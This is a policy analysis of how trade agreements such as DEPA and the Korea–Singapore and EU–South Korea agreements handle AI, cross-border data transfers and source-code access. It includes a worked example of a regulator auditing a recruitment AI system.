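A few trade agreements contain clauses about AI itself, most of which ask governments to cooperate or to consider shared principles. Many more contain binding rules on data and software that rarely mention AI but still apply to AI companies. These binding rules have had the clearer effect on AI governance so far, leading the European Commission to narrow its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, before publishing it in 2021.

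### AI clauses in other agreements

In January 2025, 16 trade agreements worldwide, about 2.5 per cent of the total, mentioned AI, according to a survey by authors from the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific in IPS's *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*. Fourteen of the 16 involved Asia-Pacific economies, and nine of those 14 had provisions specifically about AI.

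Six of the nine agreements do not name an international framework for governments to follow. The other three, the United Kingdom's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, refer to the OECD AI Principles or the Global Partnership on AI. The DEPA presumably belongs with the six, because Article 8.2 mentions internationally recognised principles without specifying whose.

The total has probably risen since, but there seems to be no later count on the same basis. The EU–South Korea digital trade agreement would not add to the nine, because it has no article on AI.

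South Korea's *Digital Partnership Agreement* with Singapore, which the two governments signed in November 2022, has an article on AI. Article 14.28 shares its main phrases with Article 8.2 of the DEPA. Both refer to the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI and to "AI Governance Frameworks", and in both, governments promise only to "endeavour" to act. Article 14.28 leaves out the DEPA's four named principles, such as explainability and fairness, but adds a promise to try to cooperate by sharing experience of AI regulations and policies.

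The UK–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement gives more guidance than the DEPA on how to regulate AI. According to IPS, the agreement's AI clause emphasises risk management, technological interoperability (different systems can work together) and technological neutrality (rules do not favour one technology over another). Interoperability and neutrality mainly help companies that sell across borders, while the DEPA's principles of fairness and explainability mainly protect people affected by AI systems.

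The EU and South Korea signed their digital trade agreement on 10 June 2026, as Executive Digest's *UE e Coreia do Sul reforçam cooperação* (2026) reported. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Digital Trade* (2025), the text published before the signing, mentions AI only in two footnotes to Article 5, which covers data transfers. One confirms that the article's ban on prior approval of data transfers does not stop governments from requiring AI products to pass certification before sale. The other lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the public policy objectives that can justify restricting data transfers. This second footnote probably has more legal effect than DEPA's Article 8.2, because a government could use it as a defence in a dispute.

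The agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The European Parliament's trade committee had recommended consent by 32 votes to five, and the full Parliament was due to vote later that month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges towards landmark digital trade pact with South Korea* (2026). The Council could then conclude the agreement for the EU. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides confirm they have completed their procedures, unless they agree on another date. It is unclear how far South Korea has got with its procedures.

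### How Singapore spread the wording

Singapore is a party to the DEPA, the UK–Singapore agreement and the Korea–Singapore agreement, and appears to have adapted a common set of ideas for each partner. The DEPA's modular design made this easy. South Korea accepted much the same AI clause twice, first in its agreement with Singapore, which it signed while its DEPA application was under way, and again when it joined the DEPA eighteen months later.

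The clause was also simple to accept because it required no change in the law, and the governments most active in this area already had AI policies. Singapore also wanted it to be easy for its companies to expand abroad.

The UK probably helped spread such wording too, by carrying ideas from one negotiation to another. Its agreements with Singapore and New Zealand both emphasise risk management, interoperability and neutrality.

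The binding rules on data and software came largely from the United States. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* describes how the country promoted them through the Trans-Pacific Partnership and later agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan, calling the result a "gold standard". The Korea–Singapore agreement contains both the AI clause and binding rules of this kind.

### The rules on data and source code

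The Korea–Singapore and EU–South Korea agreements have rules similar to the DEPA's on data transfers and server locations. For example, a Singaporean AI developer can normally collect data from users in South Korea and train a model on it in Singapore without having to use South Korean servers.

All three agreements have a similar exception for restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy objective. Such a restriction must not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and it must go no further than the objective requires. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the complaining government can point to any less restrictive measure that would have worked.

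The EU–South Korea agreement has a separate exception for personal data. A government may adopt any privacy measure as long as its law provides some generally available means of transferring the data abroad. The government does not have to show that the measure is necessary.

Negotiators introduced source-code clauses in response to forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies hand over technology, such as source code, in return for market access.

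The exceptions to source-code clauses have changed considerably. The CPTPP's clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It lets governments require changes to source code but has no provision for them to see it. Later US agreements let regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation or case. The UK–Singapore agreement goes further and exempts measures needed to monitor compliance with codes of conduct and standards, according to *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024).

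### An example: auditing a recruitment system

Suppose a South Korean regulator suspects that a foreign company's AI recruitment system discriminates against older applicants. The regulator wants to examine the system's source code. It also wants the training data, which the company collected from job applicants in South Korea, to stay in the country.

| Agreement | Can the regulator demand the source code? | Can it make the training data stay in South Korea? |
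|---|---|---|
| DEPA | Yes, because there is no source-code clause. | Only if the public policy exception applies. |
| Korea–Singapore | Yes, for an investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. | Only if a similar exception applies. |
| EU–South Korea, once in force | Yes, before or after sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate public policy objective, with safeguards against disclosure. | Only if a similar exception applies. Safe and trustworthy AI is a named objective, and there is a separate exception for personal data. |

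All three agreements would therefore let the regulator see the code. The DEPA leaves South Korea the most freedom, which matters for developers from Chile, New Zealand and Costa Rica. It would not help with a Singaporean developer, because South Korea would also have to comply with its bilateral agreement with Singapore.

Under the Korea–Singapore agreement, the company must make its code available to a government agency, law enforcement agency, regulator or judicial authority. It is unclear whether the regulator could then pass the code to an outside auditor, such as a private laboratory. The EU–South Korea agreement covers outside auditors better because it includes private bodies with delegated government power to assess whether products comply with the law.

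A law requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before selling a product in South Korea would also be riskier under the Korea–Singapore agreement than under the EU–South Korea agreement. The Korea–Singapore agreement's general rule bans this kind of condition, so South Korea would have to argue that routine submission counted as an "inspection" or "examination". The EU–South Korea agreement expressly allows regulators to require code before sale for those purposes.

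The demand to keep the training data in South Korea would be hard to defend under any of the agreements. If the regulator only needed the data for its audit, it could order the company to provide a copy or give inspectors remote access, so a tribunal would probably find that keeping all the data in the country went further than necessary. The regulator would have a better case if the company had already moved records abroad and refused to produce them.

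Privacy could be a stronger reason to restrict transfers, since job applications contain a lot of personal data. Under the EU–South Korea agreement, South Korea could restrict transfers to protect applicants if its law still offered a general way to send the data abroad, such as standard contract terms. A complete ban would not qualify for the privacy exception.

The answer would change if the company were processing the applications for a public employment service. All three agreements exclude information that someone holds or processes on behalf of a government, so South Korea could require that data to stay in the country without relying on an exception.

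### Do source-code clauses hinder audits?

*Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) argues that trade agreements affect the governance of AI through their clauses on source code. Treaties generally do not define source code, and the term's ordinary meaning is broad enough to include algorithms written in code. It may also include application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs send inputs to a system and receive its outputs. An auditor could use an API to submit thousands of nearly identical job applications and see whether age changes the result. A source-code clause might therefore obstruct this kind of test, even though the auditor does not read the main program.

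Irion's second objection is that the exceptions mostly help government bodies investigating particular cases after a product is on sale. They do not cover laws that require independent audits in advance or give researchers and journalists access. A government that passed such a law would have to rely on a treaty's general exceptions and bear the burden of proof, which could be difficult while countries still disagree about how to regulate algorithms. Outside experts can be valuable in investigations. Irion points out that American academics helped find the code Volkswagen used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

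Jones and colleagues, including Irion, argue in their policy brief that auditors can assess an AI system more thoroughly when they have more access to it. Without access to its inner workings, auditors can only test its outputs, and a weak audit can give the public false confidence. Jones and colleagues also doubt that source-code clauses do much good, because the governments known for forcing companies to disclose code have not signed treaties with such clauses. Copyright and trade-secret law already protect software, and companies can enforce those rights themselves.

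One counterargument is that the exceptions now give regulators what they need. The EU–South Korea agreement answers much of Irion's second objection, since it allows access before sale and includes private bodies acting with delegated powers. Lina Gálvez, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, said that the agreement "safeguards the EU's regulatory autonomy". The EU's existing source-code commitments also have not stopped the Commission from planning intrusive inspections. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that draft rules for enforcing the AI Act would let the Commission examine the source code and weights of general-purpose AI models.

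EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argued in *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* that the exceptions in the EU–Singapore agreement are still subject to trade law's proportionality tests. It feared that this could make the AI Act harder to enforce and discourage stricter laws later. The European Parliament approved the agreement in November 2025 and rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether it was lawful.

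The reply is mostly right about audits by a South Korean regulator, as the recruitment example shows. The critics have a stronger case about access for outsiders. The exceptions in the Korea–Singapore and EU–South Korea agreements do not mention university researchers, journalists, trade unions or consumer groups, so a law giving these groups access to a foreign company's code could breach either agreement if it made access a condition of selling the software.

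Modern AI also makes the term "source code" harder to apply. Much of what an auditor needs to examine may be in a model's training data and its weights, the numerical values set during training. Jones and colleagues think that a tribunal could reasonably interpret source code to include training data, although the dictionary definition that Irion cites, a program written in a source language, supports a narrower reading. This uncertainty matters less for regulators than for outsiders, because a broad reading would extend regulators' right of access along with the ban, and outsiders have no such right.

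Joining the CPTPP, which South Korea has considered, would make it harder to audit some foreign software. If the recruitment system were mass-market software, the CPTPP clause would cover it, and that clause gives regulators no express right to see the code. South Korea would have to justify its demand for the code under the general exceptions or negotiate different terms.

Some governments have become more cautious about these rules. The United States withdrew its support for source-code and data-flow provisions in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate AI and other digital technologies. New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal found that the CPTPP's version did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms. South Korea has continued to accept them.

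The DEPA's rule against demanding encryption keys sets a related limit. Jones and colleagues warn that developers could encrypt AI systems to avoid scrutiny, and that such rules could stop governments from specifying which encryption methods companies must use. The DEPA's rule would mainly affect commercial goods that contain AI, such as medical devices.

### Have AI clauses aligned national rules?

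There is good evidence that AI clauses have spread shared wording, but little evidence that they have changed national policy. IPS notes that the main contributors include Singapore, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, which already have AI policies and related laws. Similar rules in these countries could reflect those earlier policies, or the OECD principles, rather than a trade agreement. South Korea's AI Basic Act is consistent with this explanation, since lawmakers began introducing AI bills before the country applied to join the DEPA.

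Alongside the treaties, South Korea and Singapore agreed to a memorandum on AI cooperation in 2022, and Australia reached similar arrangements with both in 2024. These are evidence that officials are willing to work together, but not that any government has rewritten a rule as a result. Stronger evidence would be a ministry changing a draft law because of an AI clause, or a regulator accepting safety tests from another country.

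Trade commitments on source code changed the text of the European Commission's draft AI Act. According to Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, a trade policy newsletter, the Commission's trade department asked to remove references to "full" access to source code. It wanted authorities to see the code only when checking whether a high-risk system complied with the law, and to keep it confidential. All the requested changes appeared in the published draft. The effect was modest because authorities kept their access for compliance checks. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI clause has changed an AI law in this way.

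Agreements on technical standards may be a more practical way to align national rules. Article 22 of the EU–South Korea agreement requires the two sides to try to use arrangements for accepting each other's product assessments. If they applied this to AI, a South Korean laboratory could test a system once for both markets, and regulators would have to agree on what the test should measure. However, this is another best-endeavours clause, and the agreement does not commit either side to recognising AI tests.

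Countries with less developed AI policies could provide a better test of whether AI clauses influence domestic policy. Cambodia, which concluded a trade agreement with the United Arab Emirates, is one of the few least developed countries to have an AI provision in such an agreement. If Cambodia later based its domestic rules on that provision, it would be easier to argue that the treaty had shaped them.
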